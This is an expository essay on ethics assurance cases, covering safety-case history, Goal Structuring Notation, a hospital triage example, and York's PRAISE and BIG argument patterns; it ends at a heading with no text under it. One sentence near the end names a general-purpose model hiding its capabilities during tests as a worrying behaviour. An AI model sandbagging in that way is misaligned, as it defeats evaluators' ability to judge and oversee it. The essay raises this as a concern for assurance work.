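# How ethics assurance arguments turn moral principles into explicit claims

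## Assurance cases and the moral premises inside them

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers have written such cases for oil platforms, railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft. The property is usually safety, in which case the argument is called a safety case. Some AI ethics researchers now want to use the same method to argue that a system has moral properties, such as being fair or being ethically acceptable to use overall. These ethics assurance arguments have to include reasons and evidence on questions that a safety case often settles in a line or two, such as whether a system's benefits justify its remaining risks.

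Safety cases have always involved moral questions, because anyone who calls a system "acceptably safe" has already judged how much risk other people should bear and for what purpose.

### Where safety cases came from

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put some of his main recommendations into law. The regulations required operators to submit a safety case for every installation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator of workplace safety. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), an operator had to demonstrate that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that it had cut, or would cut, the risk to workers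 from major accidents to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". After 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully run an installation on the UK continental shelf without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

Safety cases have raised a moral question from the start, because engineering alone cannot settle which risks are reasonable. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed practice in six British industries and found that "reasonably practicable" caused difficulty at onshore chemical sites too, where companies had to work out whether they had controlled a risk well enough. They also link Piper Alpha and the 1976 chemical plant accident in Seveso, Italy, to a wider public discussion about which risks a society will tolerate in exchange for which benefits.

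The same review describes a move away from prescriptive regulation, under which a company claimed safety by meeting a list of technical requirements. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets goals and the company has to argue that it has met them. The UK Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment in 1996, and gradually added the requirement to its rules for ships, land systems and military aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority published guidance in 2006 on safety cases for aerodromes and air traffic services. AI is a recent addition. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes safety cases as becoming central to AI governance, although developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it.

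Safety cases have spread widely, but it is less clear how well they work. In the regulator's own evaluation, managers were broadly positive, and nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the 1992 regulations had directly influenced their safety management. Most of the others credited the Cullen Report, which makes it hard to separate the effect of writing a case from the effect of the disaster.

At least one safety case has also failed badly. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recounted in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the original manufacturers had spent four years on a safety case and concluded that the aircraft was safe. The crews and engineers who operated it took no part. Forty per cent of the risks, including the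 fatal one, were still open or lacked proper mitigation. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable, but he complained in part that the people writing them set out to argue that an aircraft was safe and did not ask what might make it unsafe. A team that sets out to argue that its system is ethical could easily fail to ask what might make it unethical.

### A small argument in GSN

Many assurance cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing an argument as a diagram. Researchers at the University of York developed it in the early 1990s. REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation*, a case study from the UK's national assessment of university research, reports that industrial users wanted to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. The York group therefore combined the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument with a software engineering technique for breaking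 large goals into smaller ones. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, publishes the current definition in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which has six core elements.

An invented example can show all six. Suppose a hospital wants to use software that ranks patients arriving at its emergency department by how urgently they need care. The safety argument for the software might look like this.

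| Element | Symbol | Text in the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The triage tool is acceptably safe for use in the emergency department. |
| Context C1 | Box with rounded ends | "Emergency department" means the adult department of this hospital at its present staffing. |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argument over the two safeguards against a wrong ranking: the accuracy of the tool and the check by nurses. |
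| Assumption A1, beside S1 | Oval marked A | Future patients will resemble the patients in the hospital's past records. |
| Justification J1, beside S1 | Oval marked J | The benefit of shorter waits justifies the risk that remains. |
| Goal G2, under S1 | Rectangle | The tool ranks fewer than 1 in 200 urgent patients as non-urgent. |
| Goal G3, under S1 | Rectangle | Nurses correct at least nine in ten of these wrong rankings before they delay treatment. |
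| Solution Sn1, under G2 | Circle | Validation study on past patient records |
| Solution Sn2, under G3 | Circle | Report on supervised trial shifts |

The goals are the argument's claims. G1 is the top-level goal, which everything else supports. The strategy explains why someone who accepts G2 and G3 should also accept G1. Each line of argument ends in a solution, GSN's term for a reference to an item of evidence. Arrows with solid heads run down from each claim to its support.

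Context, assumption and justification elements sit to the side, connected by arrows with hollow heads. Context fixes the scope or the meaning of a term. An assumption is a statement the author takes as true, in SCSC's words "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A justification gives the author's reason for a choice. Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches them, so A1 also applies to G2 and the validation study. A justification applies only to its own element. GSN permits no support arrow out of any of these three elements, so an author cannot draw an argument for J1 beneath it.

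Even a well-built argument of this kind does not prove its top-level goal. Its support is *defeasible*, meaning that new evidence can overturn it. Suppose that a bad influenza season fills the department with patients unlike those in the records, and the tool starts to miss one urgent case in 50. G2 is then false and G1 has lost part of its support, even though the original reasoning was sound given the evidence available at the time. SCSC lets a critic add a counter-claim or counter-evidence with a dashed arrow, and a cross through an element marks it as defeated. SCSC also states that drawing an argument in GSN does nothing to establish that the argument is true.

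### What "acceptably" depends on

Suppose the evidence is excellent and both sub-goals hold. If the department sees 10,000 urgent patients a year, the tool could rank nearly 50 of them as non-urgent. Nurses catch nine in ten of those errors, so up to about five people a year who need urgent care would still wait too long for it.

The validation study and the trial shifts support the estimate of five, and better studies would support it more firmly, but no study of the tool's accuracy can show that five is few enough to be acceptably safe. The step from "about five" to "acceptable" depends on J1, which is a *normative premise*, meaning a statement about what is acceptable, fair, justified or owed, as opposed to what is the case. A1 has just as little supporting argument, but it is a factual statement, and next year's admissions will show whether it was right.

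The triage example is not unusually careless, since SCSC advises authors that they may leave "safe" undefined in the top-level goal because the argument underneath supplies the meaning. In SCSC's main worked example, the claim that a factory press is "acceptably safe to operate" rests partly on the claim that each hazard is "sufficiently mitigated". This replaces one evaluative word with another, and someone still has to define what counts as sufficient.

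*Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) reproduces another example from the standard that goes further. In it, a control system is acceptably safe if, among other things, one hazard has a probability below one in a million per year and another has a probability below one in a thousand. The basis for these thresholds is a context element that reads "Tolerability targets" and refers to another document. A reader who wonders why one in a thousand is tolerable has to look in that document.

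Graydon examined a more technical problem, which is that engineers disagree about what a context element does. He set out several readings, one of which he drew from a style of safety argument that comes with a separate confidence argument (an argument giving reasons to trust parts of the main one). On that reading, an author who attaches a context element also makes an unstated claim that the thing it refers to is fit for its role. If the reading is right, an author who attaches a list of tolerability targets implicitly claims that they are the right targets, which is a moral claim when the targets concern how often people may come to harm.

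Justification elements have a similar status. SCSC's published mapping from GSN to a related data format, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, turns an assumption into a claim labelled "assumed" and a justification into a claim labelled "axiomatic". J1 was therefore already a claim, but one labelled as needing no argument.

### Promoting a premise

*Promoting a premise* means rewriting a normative premise from a side note as a goal that needs support of its own. In the triage case the author deletes J1 and adds a new goal, G4, beneath G1: "The benefit of the tool justifies the risk that remains." G1 now depends on G4 as much as on G2 and G3, and G4 calls for sub-goals:

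- **G5, who benefits:** "Patients in the department wait less for treatment because of the tool." The hospital could support this with waiting times from before and during the trial, broken down by type of patient.
- **G6, who bears the risk:** "The hospital has identified the patients whom a wrong ranking is most likely to harm." Here the evidence would be the validation study again, this time with error rates by age, first language and condition.
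- **G7, whether the exchange is fair:** "The division of benefit and risk between these groups is fair."

G5 and G6 are mostly factual, and checking them can reveal details that J1 omits. Perhaps the people who wait less mainly have sprains and cuts, while the five whom the tool fails are mainly older patients whose heart attacks do not cause the usual chest pain. J1 would read the same either way, because it lists a benefit and a risk without mentioning that they may fall on different people.

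G7, by contrast, is as normative as J1 was, only narrower, and there is no obvious document to put in the circle beneath it. The authors might argue that no group is worse off than when nurses did all the ranking, or that representatives of the older patients have agreed to the arrangement. These arguments rest on different ideas of fairness, and the choice between them is another normative premise, which the authors could leave as a side note or promote in turn. Promotion makes the moral judgement smaller and easier to find, but does not remove it.

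A sceptical doctor could have disputed J1 in the original argument, since SCSC allows a reviewer to challenge any element, including a justification. But the doctor would have had to notice the premise first and then build the counter-argument. Once the premise is a goal, the author has to support it. GSN also has a mark, a hollow diamond, for a goal or strategy that its author has not yet developed, but no such mark for a justification. A diamond under G7 therefore makes the gap in the case visible, whereas J1 looked finished with nothing under it.

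Ordinary good practice with the notation gives some support for promotion. SCSC warns against "load-bearing" strategies, in which an author puts a claim in the description of the reasoning, because such claims never get support and readers may not recognise them as claims. It also tells authors not to use context elements for material that supports a claim. Justifications are a harder case because they are meant to give reasons for choices. A fair test is to suppose the justification is false and see whether the argument still holds. By this test, G1 depends on J1. If the tool shortened nobody's wait, few people would accept five harmed patients a year from its use, and G1 would fail even if G2 and G3 were still true.

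Turning a premise into explicit goals makes the argument longer. One sentence in an oval has become four goals, with at least two new analyses to run, and an argument for a real system may contain many such sentences. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts that were yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". Authors who turned every normative premise they could find into goals might make the important ones hard to see, so they need some way to choose which premises to expand.

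### Patterns and the four principles

In a single case, the author decides whether to promote a premise, and may have good reasons to leave an awkward one in the margin. An *argument pattern* takes away some of that discretion. It is a reusable template for building cases, each of which covers a particular system with its own evidence. In GSN, a pattern has placeholders for the particulars, as in "{System} is acceptably safe for use in {setting}", and symbols for the parts that an author may repeat, omit or choose between. SCSC asks pattern writers to describe when the pattern applies and what work remains after someone has used it. Anyone who builds a case from the pattern normally has to replace every placeholder before delivering the finished argument. (Lee and colleagues call the full blueprint a template and keep "pattern" for smaller reusable pieces of reasoning.) If a pattern includes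 G4 to G7, every hospital that adopts it has to address them or visibly remove them.

The moral claims in a pattern could come from the "top-level normative goals" for AI in the ICO's *Annexe 5*, such as fairness, responsibility and safety. This guidance from the UK's data protection regulator is currently under review. One of its sample claims, under fairness, is that the outcome a system learns to predict does not reflect structural bias. Such bias would be a concern for a triage tool that had learned from nurses' past decisions.

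Another answer comes from medicine. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles for doctors and medical researchers. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, restate them for AI roughly as follows:

- **Beneficence:** the people whom a system affects should gain from its use.
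- **Non-maleficence:** its use should not do them harm that nothing justifies.
- **Respect for autonomy:** they should remain able to live and act on their own reasons.
- **Justice:** benefits and risks should fall equitably among them.

Comparing the list with the triage example shows that G5 to G7 deal with benefit, risk and fairness but not autonomy. None of them addresses whether patients know that software has ranked them, or whether they can ask for a nurse's judgement instead.

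Porter and colleagues report that public and private bodies published well over 80 major sets of ethical principles for AI between 2014 and 2019, among them the Asilomar Principles, the Montréal Declaration and the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Reviewers who compared the documents found much the same values in them, including transparency, justice, privacy, responsibility and dignity. Several writers and the OECD have noted that many of these values fit under the four principles of medical ethics. Porter and colleagues place well-being and sustainability under beneficence, security and privacy under non-maleficence, consent and human control under autonomy, and equity under justice.

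The four principles fit AI imperfectly in places. Non-discrimination appears under two of them. Transparency does not derive from any of the four, so Porter and colleagues add it as a supporting principle. They suggest that trust and solidarity would follow if people acted on the other principles. The meaning of autonomy also changes. In medicine it mainly protects patients from paternalistic doctors, whereas in AI the concern is people's control over their lives as software takes over decisions.

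Porter and colleagues claim only that the agreement is a starting point, and that principles doctors have found usable may also suit engineers with no training in philosophy. That seems about right. The declarations are evidence of what organisations were willing to endorse, but endorsing a principle is fairly easy, and two hospitals that both endorse justice could still disagree completely about G7. The principles give someone writing a pattern a short list of places to look for premises worth promoting. Porter and colleagues built their pattern, PRAISE, around all four principles, in a single argument that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable. In Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, a project team instead builds a separate case for a goal such as fairness and works out for itself what that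 goal requires.

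## The York view: one argument for overall ethical acceptability

Porter and colleagues put all of PRAISE under one top-level goal because they think a team has to weigh the ethical concerns about a system together. Most existing tools, such as technical standards, dataset audits and fairness metrics, deal with one value at a time. A developer can get good results from all of them and still not know whether it is right to use the system.

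Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary service of driverless "robo-taxis" in a city centre. Even if the operator obtained a favourable safety case, privacy assessment and fairness audit, all free of mistakes, the city's human taxi drivers could still lose their work and get nothing in return. The values also affect one another. Extra cameras might help the taxis avoid pedestrians while recording more of what those pedestrians do, so safety and privacy teams working separately would disagree about whether to install them.

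They think an assurance case suits this job because it can combine very different kinds of evidence, and because people without specialist training can follow the argument and dispute it. They also object to the habit of treating ethics as an addition to safety. Avoiding harm is itself an ethical aim, so they make the safety argument one part of the ethical argument.

Porter and colleagues fix the main structure of the PRAISE argument in advance, whereas some other researchers let the people a system affects design the argument from the start. In PRAISE, those people help build and check each case, and their objections may lead the team to revise the structure.

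### The top-level goal and its definition

The top-level goal, which Porter and colleagues label HG1, is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. The first letter of a label gives the module, GSN's term for a section of a large argument with its own diagram: H for the highest-level module, B for beneficence, N for non-maleficence, A for autonomy and J for justice. The second letter gives the type of element: G for a goal, C for context and A for a strategy.

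Several context elements narrow the claim. For the robo-taxi, the purpose (HC2) is to carry passengers within an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which engineers intend the vehicle to work. The planned usage (HC3) is to take people from the main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. HC4 describes the vehicle, including its ability to drive without human help. HC5 covers the local population, the usual traffic and the limits of the area. A successful case would therefore not cover the same taxis on a motorway or in another city.

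The goal concerns use because Porter and colleagues want one claim that covers both bad design and bad use. Somebody can misuse a well-engineered taxi, and considerate passengers cannot make up for a manufacturer that exploited its workers. A team must then decide how widely to look. A case might include the miners who extract minerals for the hardware, the people who label training images, people in ten years' time, or future generations. Porter and colleagues leave the limits open, but they warn that a team which narrows the scope to keep the work manageable may slip into "wilful myopia".

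HC1 defines the use of a system as "ethically acceptable" if "affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it" in that context. The test is hypothetical and depends on whether a group would have good grounds to object. People can object without good grounds, so an actual protest does not defeat HG1, nor does the absence of protest support it. A rival taxi firm that opposes the service only because it wants the station to itself has weak grounds. Residents who would face a higher risk of injury so that travellers can save a few minutes have much better grounds.

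The idea comes from the social contract tradition, which justifies arrangements by the agreement that rational people of equal moral status would reach. The emphasis on rejection follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In his approach, people look for a conclusion that others with the same aim could not reject, rather than simply pursuing their own advantage.

Under this definition, a large total benefit is not enough. In the triage example, HC1 directs attention to the older patients whose heart attacks the tool misses and the reason the hospital could give them. If their objection is reasonable, the claim fails, however many other people gain. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold is higher than much proposed regulation would set. The University of York's web page on the pattern, *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)*, repeats their suggestion that it could be a "gold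 standard".

PRAISE turns many moral premises into explicit claims, but it states HC1, itself a large normative premise, in a context element with no argument beneath it. The pattern includes a confidence argument that the chosen principles are a plausible basis for ethically acceptable use, but that argument does not cover HC1. As a result, no goal requires the team to answer someone who thinks a system is acceptable whenever it does more good than harm overall.

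### Justice as the immediate support

Only the justice argument supports HG1 directly. Its goal (JG1) is that the distribution of benefits, tolerable remaining risks and tolerable constraints on autonomy is equitable across all affected stakeholders. Porter and colleagues argue that nobody could reasonably reject a system with such a distribution, so by HC1 its use would be ethically acceptable. An equitable distribution must recognise existing injustices and differences between groups and treat people fairly in light of them, but it need not be equal.

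The beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy arguments support the justice argument in two ways. First, their conclusions enter it as separate claims that the system provides benefits, does not cause unjustified harm and does not unduly constrain anyone. Second, each of the three arguments produces a matrix, a table of its results for each group, and the team uses the three matrices together to judge the distribution across groups.

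The pattern needs both routes. A test of distribution alone might miss the problem with a taxi service that was equally dangerous and useless for everybody, because its effects would be spread evenly. Another service could bring real benefits and only small risks, but give all the benefits to people who bear none of the risks.

### Benefits and harms

Porter and colleagues expect a team to start with benefits. Goal BG1 is that the system benefits particular groups, which the team has to name. For the robo-taxis, Porter and colleagues list six: passengers, other people in the area such as pedestrians and residents, workers who develop and run the service, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. Passengers might travel more easily and pay less. Pedestrians and residents might have safer streets and cleaner air. The manufacturer and operator would mainly make money, and the council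 might cut its costs.

The team supports BG1 by claiming that each group receives specific benefits (BG2), that the team has identified these benefits appropriately (BG3) and that they will last as long as the system is in use (BG4). Most of the team's work is in supporting BG3, which requires it to classify the kind of benefit, such as financial or environmental (BG5), and establish how likely the benefit is (BG6) and how much it matters to the group (BG7).

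BG6 needs empirical evidence, perhaps from trials before launch, that people travel more easily or that the streets are safer. BG7 is harder to support because a slightly shorter journey could mean little to a commuter but a great deal to someone who struggles to walk to a bus stop. Porter and colleagues suggest consulting the people concerned, but they regard how to measure such impacts as an open question. For BG4, the operator has to monitor each benefit over time (BG8), which here includes continuing to measure air quality.

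Monitoring is useful because developers have an incentive to promise benefits that never arrive. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's remark that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", but they let a team count a future benefit if there is good reason to expect it. The benefits matrix records what each group gains.

The non-maleficence argument has almost the same structure. Its goal (NG1) is that the system does not cause unjustified harm to the groups who bear its risks. The team has to show that it has identified the type (NG5), likelihood (NG6) and severity (NG7) of each hazard, and that it will control the hazard while the system is in use (NG4). As with benefits, claims about likelihood need empirical evidence from testing and later monitoring.

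The range of hazards is much wider than in most safety cases. For the robo-taxis it includes injuries to passengers and pedestrians, but also anxiety, intrusive cameras, economic exclusion, exploitation in the supply chain and damage to the environment. Detection software may also work less well for people who are underrepresented in its training data. Porter and colleagues treat this bias as a hazard because they find it more practical to deal with it here, although philosophers usually class discrimination as an injustice. Questions of fairness come up again in the justice argument.

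Engineers have established methods for analysing physical hazards. Porter and colleagues concede that for psychological harm, invasions of privacy, bias and economic exclusion, researchers still have to work out how to specify and measure the hazard and what level is tolerable. This is a serious gap because the module's output is a residual risk matrix, which records the *tolerable* risks that remain for each group. Without a threshold, a team can describe the remaining surveillance and argue that pedestrians should accept it, but it cannot compare the surveillance with an agreed limit.

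Porter and colleagues allow that a remaining risk may be justifiable because it is small and improbable, because the people who bear it also benefit, or because the benefits are overriding, as they may be in urgent medical treatment. A team therefore has to consider the benefits to finish the non-maleficence argument, which strengthens the case for keeping the two together. This also makes the structure a little awkward, because NG1 is supposed to support the claim about distribution, yet whether a harm is unjustified may depend on how the benefits and risks are distributed. In practice a team would probably have to move back and forth between the modules.

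### Five ways to constrain autonomy

The autonomy argument covers a smaller set of people, mainly those close to the system. For the robo-taxis, these are passengers, pedestrians, residents and other road users, including human taxi drivers, as well as workers directly affected by the production of the vehicles. The goal (AG1) is that the system does not unduly constrain their autonomy.

Four of the sub-goals concern what Porter and colleagues call rational control, and two of these protect people's ability to think for themselves. The system must not unduly nudge or coerce people (AG5), because they should be able to form their own well-reasoned preferences. A taxi that kept proposing a stop at a sponsor's shop would be a problem under AG5. The system also must not deceive or misinform people (AG6), because they need true beliefs to decide well. A taxi that always understated the length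 of the journey would fail AG6 even if nobody was physically harmed. Porter and colleagues do not prescribe particular evidence for these two claims, but an operator could support them by reviewing the prompts that passengers see and comparing estimated and actual journey times.

The less familiar AG7 requires the system to be *reasons-responsive*, meaning that it responds to the features of a situation that the people it affects would want it to respond to. For example, a lone passenger at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party, but a route planner that used only distance and empty seats could still make the stop. The team can learn about such reasons only by talking to people while it is still designing the service. Different groups may also disagree about which reasons count. The stag party, for instance, would want the taxi to stop because they need to get home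 too. Porter and colleagues leave such conflicts for further work.

Under AG8, people should be able to give informed consent, which requires relevant information and a real chance to agree or opt out. The team should consult them before the launch to learn what information they need. Passengers can consent by choosing to ride, but it is hard to see how a pedestrian could opt out of a taxi service on a public street. Porter and colleagues think it acceptable for trustworthy regulators to consent on people's behalf where individual consent is not feasible. This may be the only workable arrangement, but it changes the claim. Evidence of a regulator's approval shows that a public body judged the taxis suitable, but a pedestrian who never had a choice could fairly say that this is not consent.

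The remaining sub-goal (AG9), on physical control, is that people nearby should be able to stop or avoid a taxi that starts to malfunction. To support this claim, a team would have to show that those people have enough time, knowledge and skill to intervene, and that they can reach the controls. Where a person cannot take over, the taxi needs an automatic way of stopping safely.

The module produces a human autonomy matrix, which records the constraints that the team has addressed for each group. Porter and colleagues say that what makes a constraint "undue" is also still open to debate.

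If a team set the three matrices side by side, the robo-taxi examples would give rows like these:

| Group | Benefits | Remaining risks | Constraints on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy | Unwelcome stops, difficulty in taking control |
| Pedestrians and residents | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, stress, cameras, biased detection | Little chance to opt out, nudges to daily behaviour |
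| Human taxi drivers | None listed | Loss of work | Little chance to opt out of sharing the road |
| Workers in development and supply | Income | Exploitation | Possible constraints during production |
| Manufacturer and operator | Revenue | Financial, legal and reputational damage | Outside the scope of the module |

The taxi drivers appear on the list of people at risk but not on the list of beneficiaries. If risks and benefits were assessed separately, both lists could be accurate and no one might notice the difference, but a combined table makes the empty cell easy to see. In the remaining steps of the justice argument, the team responds by removing unacceptable combinations of roles, checking for entrenched inequality and seeking agreement on the rest.

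### Transparency and responsibility

Transparency, the supporting principle, has its own module. Porter and colleagues distinguish *machine transparency*, which concerns how the system works and why it produced a particular output, from *assurance transparency*, which concerns the human decisions behind it. If bad weather degrades a taxi's sensors, for example, the software could warn a remote operator that, unless conditions improve, a person will have to take over or the taxi will make an emergency stop. The operator needs this machine transparency to take control safely. If a fleet kept failing to hand over control in certain places, investigators would need assurance transparency, such as records of why the developers had changed the training data.

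PRAISE takes its standard for good information from the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims of cooperative conversation. The information should be of the right quantity, truthful, relevant and easy to understand. Each maxim becomes a goal in the transparency module (TG3 to TG6). Porter and colleagues admit they cannot yet say how a team would establish the right quantity.

In both taxi examples, the information is valuable because of what it allows someone to do, and this is the main reason for giving transparency a supporting role. More transparency can do harm. A company can hide an awkward fact among too many documents, use information about its customers against them or weaken its security by publishing too much. If transparency were a core principle, a team might count some of these disclosures in the system's favour.

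PRAISE has no goal about who is responsible for an accident. Porter and colleagues leave responsibility out because it is a complex subject with its own methods, particularly in law. They expect that a separate argument about responsibility could eventually connect to the pattern.

That is a sensible way to limit a research project, but it leaves an argument for *overall* acceptability incomplete. A pedestrian might reasonably reject a service in which nobody would be liable for her injuries, and none of the modules would clearly cover her objection. Porter and colleagues also bring in responsibility informally. They suggest that a malfunctioning taxi should perhaps stop safely before it hands control to anyone, so that the people inside do not become "moral crumple zones", blamed for events they had little control over.

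### What PRAISE adds to a safety case

A safety case for the robo-taxis would have to show that they were acceptably safe, so it could succeed even if hardly anyone wanted to ride in them. Any mention of their benefits might appear in a justification element, as in the triage example. PRAISE turns the claim that a system benefits someone into a goal, which the team has to support with evidence about who benefits, how likely the benefit is and how much it matters. Porter and colleagues observe that several declarations of AI principles include the idea that AI should benefit humanity, but that regulators do not seem to be acting on it.

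The pattern also turns claims about consent, deception, non-physical harm and the distribution of effects into explicit goals. Several of these goals still contain evaluative words. Risks must be "tolerable", constraints must not be "undue" and the distribution must be "equitable". Context elements explain some of these words in general terms, but they don't specify how much surveillance is tolerable in a five-mile stretch of city. A team could fill in every part of the pattern and still rely on judgements it had given no reasons for.

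Porter and colleagues might not regard this as a defect, because they present the pattern as an aid to human deliberation. They do not want computers to automate the reasoning or people to work through the template mechanically. On a checklist, a tick beside "consent" settles the question, but an explicit argument lets a critic agree that the regulator approved the taxis, deny that this amounts to consent, and point out that AG8 is no longer supported.

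The notation cannot ensure that anyone uses it this way. A hurried team could write a plausible sentence under each goal and produce a diagram that looked much like a careful team's. The Nimrod safety case also had the proper form. Porter and colleagues hope to reduce this danger by involving the people the system affects, which would at least give the team some readers with a reason to look for faults.

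Joining everything into one argument also has a disadvantage. An operator with excellent evidence on safety but poor evidence on consent can say which modules it has supported, but has not supported HG1. That is the right result if the lack of consent gives pedestrians a reasonable objection. But it also means that a very demanding claim is only as well supported as the weakest of several kinds of evidence, some of which nobody yet knows how to measure. An engineer might reasonably prefer to defend a few modest claims well.

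Porter and colleagues describe PRAISE as a conceptual model. They do not explain how a team would carry out the analysis at each stage, and they leave complications out of their robo-taxi example, such as the difference between the safety of one vehicle and the safety of the traffic as a whole. They expect that teams will sometimes lack a baseline, such as a record of how anxious pedestrians felt before the taxis arrived, and suggest entering this uncertainty in the matrices so that people can consider it when judging the distribution. The group has since tried PRAISE on a real product, Dora, a conversational system for healthcare, working with its maker, Ufonia.

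### The BIG argument

PRAISE covers safety but gives no detailed method for showing that a vehicle or a machine-learning model is safe. The York group had already developed such methods, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines them with PRAISE. The paper responds to a split in the field. Engineers who assure cars or medical software usually start with a particular use. Researchers who study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, had mostly asked whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, without considering a particular use.

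BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety alside values such as fairness and autonomy. An integrated argument connects social, ethical and technical claims so that people can trace how one affects another. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, for example by starting from hazards.

*The BIG Argument*, the University of York's web page on the approach, lists the three methods the approach combines. Besides PRAISE, these are SACE, for the safety of autonomous systems in complex environments, and AMLAS, for machine-learning components. Habli and colleagues add a fourth part for general-purpose models, adapted from an earlier proposal by Clymer and others.

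| Part of BIG | Source of the pattern | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | PRAISE | The use of the system will be ethically acceptable. |
| System safety | SACE | The system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. |
| Model with a specific purpose | AMLAS | The model satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment. |
| General-purpose model | Adapted from Clymer and others | The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. |

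The ethical argument is at the top, supported by one or more system safety arguments, which are supported in turn by arguments about models. So although Habli and colleagues write about safety cases, the top-level claim is about ethical acceptability.

This arrangement lets a team trace a moral claim to a design decision. One of their examples is software that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden drop in the dose can leave a patient's blood pressure dangerously low, and a sudden rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. Clinicians had made a large change between consecutive doses in 60 of 2,160 past patient cases, or about 3 per cent. The original software would have done so in 756, or 35 per cent. The developers added a penalty for large dose changes to the formula that guides the model's training, and gave the model information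 about the relative change in dose. After retraining, the number fell to 170, or 8 per cent.

Habli and colleagues rightly say that this is much closer to the clinicians' behaviour, but it is still nearly three times their rate. Further tests could make the figure more precise, but they would not show that patients should accept it. In BIG, whether a risk is proportionate is a question for the justice argument, where the team has to consider what the patients get in return. If the team decided that 8 per cent was too high, the same chain of claims would lead back to the penalty in the training formula.

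The justification for moral thresholds can still end up outside the main argument. In another example, a satellite system detects wildfires and alerts the emergency services. It must identify 95 per cent of the active fires that its instrument picks up in the area, and its false alarms must not exceed the average of an existing alert service, 52 a month. These figures enter the system safety argument through a context element, and a separate confidence argument is supposed to justify them. This is better than only citing a document of targets, because someone has to give reasons. But the reasons for tolerating one missed fire in 20 concern the people who live nearby, and a reader of the main argument could easily overlook those reasons.

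### Whether the moral goals keep their place

BIG keeps the formal structure of PRAISE almost intact. Justice still supports the claim of ethical acceptability, the same three modules still support justice, and transparency still assists them all. The wording of the justice goal is also essentially the same. Habli and colleagues say explicitly that developers should not pursue safety at the unjustified expense of fairness or autonomy.

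To support the moral goals, York's guidance now offers two developed methods for producing evidence about safety, with stages, requirements and tests, but no comparable method for beneficence or autonomy. A robo-taxi company that followed the guidance would find far more help in showing that its software recognises pedestrians than in showing that its service has improved people's lives. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements are scarce.

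The role of autonomy also differs slightly between the two papers. Porter and colleagues treat it as an important human right, which a system could violate without hurting anyone. Habli and colleagues stress that safety is involved in all the moral modules, and their example is that people who lack autonomy cannot oversee an AI system effectively and so become a weaker safeguard. Both points can be true, but a team that valued autonomy only for its contribution to oversight would have no reason to worry about AG5 or AG6 for a taxi passenger, who does not oversee the system.

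To help fill the gap in methods, Habli and colleagues suggest an approach called SLEEC, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. They describe a robot that helps people with limited movement get dressed at home. The robot also monitors the user, controls the heating, lighting and curtains, and can contact a support team. Designers work with stakeholders from several disciplines to turn broad concerns such as privacy, dignity and autonomy into specific rules, which they then write in a formal language. These rules can conflict, as when a partly undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains and a rule about following requests could clash with one about protecting privacy.

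Encoding rules in this way is consistent with the insistence that PRAISE is not an algorithm if SLEEC specifies how the robot should behave while people still decide whether its use is acceptable. The sample list of concerns for the robot leaves out justice, which is understandable when designers are thinking about one person in one home. But Habli and colleagues mention that such robots could reduce the need for traditional care services, which would put care workers in much the same position as the taxi drivers. A justice argument for the robot would have to include these workers, whom rules for good behaviour in the bedroom would probably leave out.

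The moral goals are harder to apply to general-purpose models. HG1 needs an intended purpose, an intended context and a set of affected stakeholders, and the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot specify any of these at release. Habli and colleagues accept that some behaviour, such as hiding capabilities during tests, is worrying in any context. They therefore include the claim that a model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes (GPG1), and insist that anyone making this claim define "unacceptable outcomes". As with HC1, the definition goes into a context element.

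Habli and colleagues would have teams assess the risk of actual harm as soon as someone has chosen a context for the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) again ties the safety case to deployment in a given context. This works well for a hospital or a taxi company that builds a product on a model. But the earlier decision to release the model may affect more people than any one product does. BIG includes a safety claim for the model itself, but it has no obvious place for an argument about who benefits from that release and who bears the risks.

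## The Turing Institute view: separate ethical goals worked out by the project team

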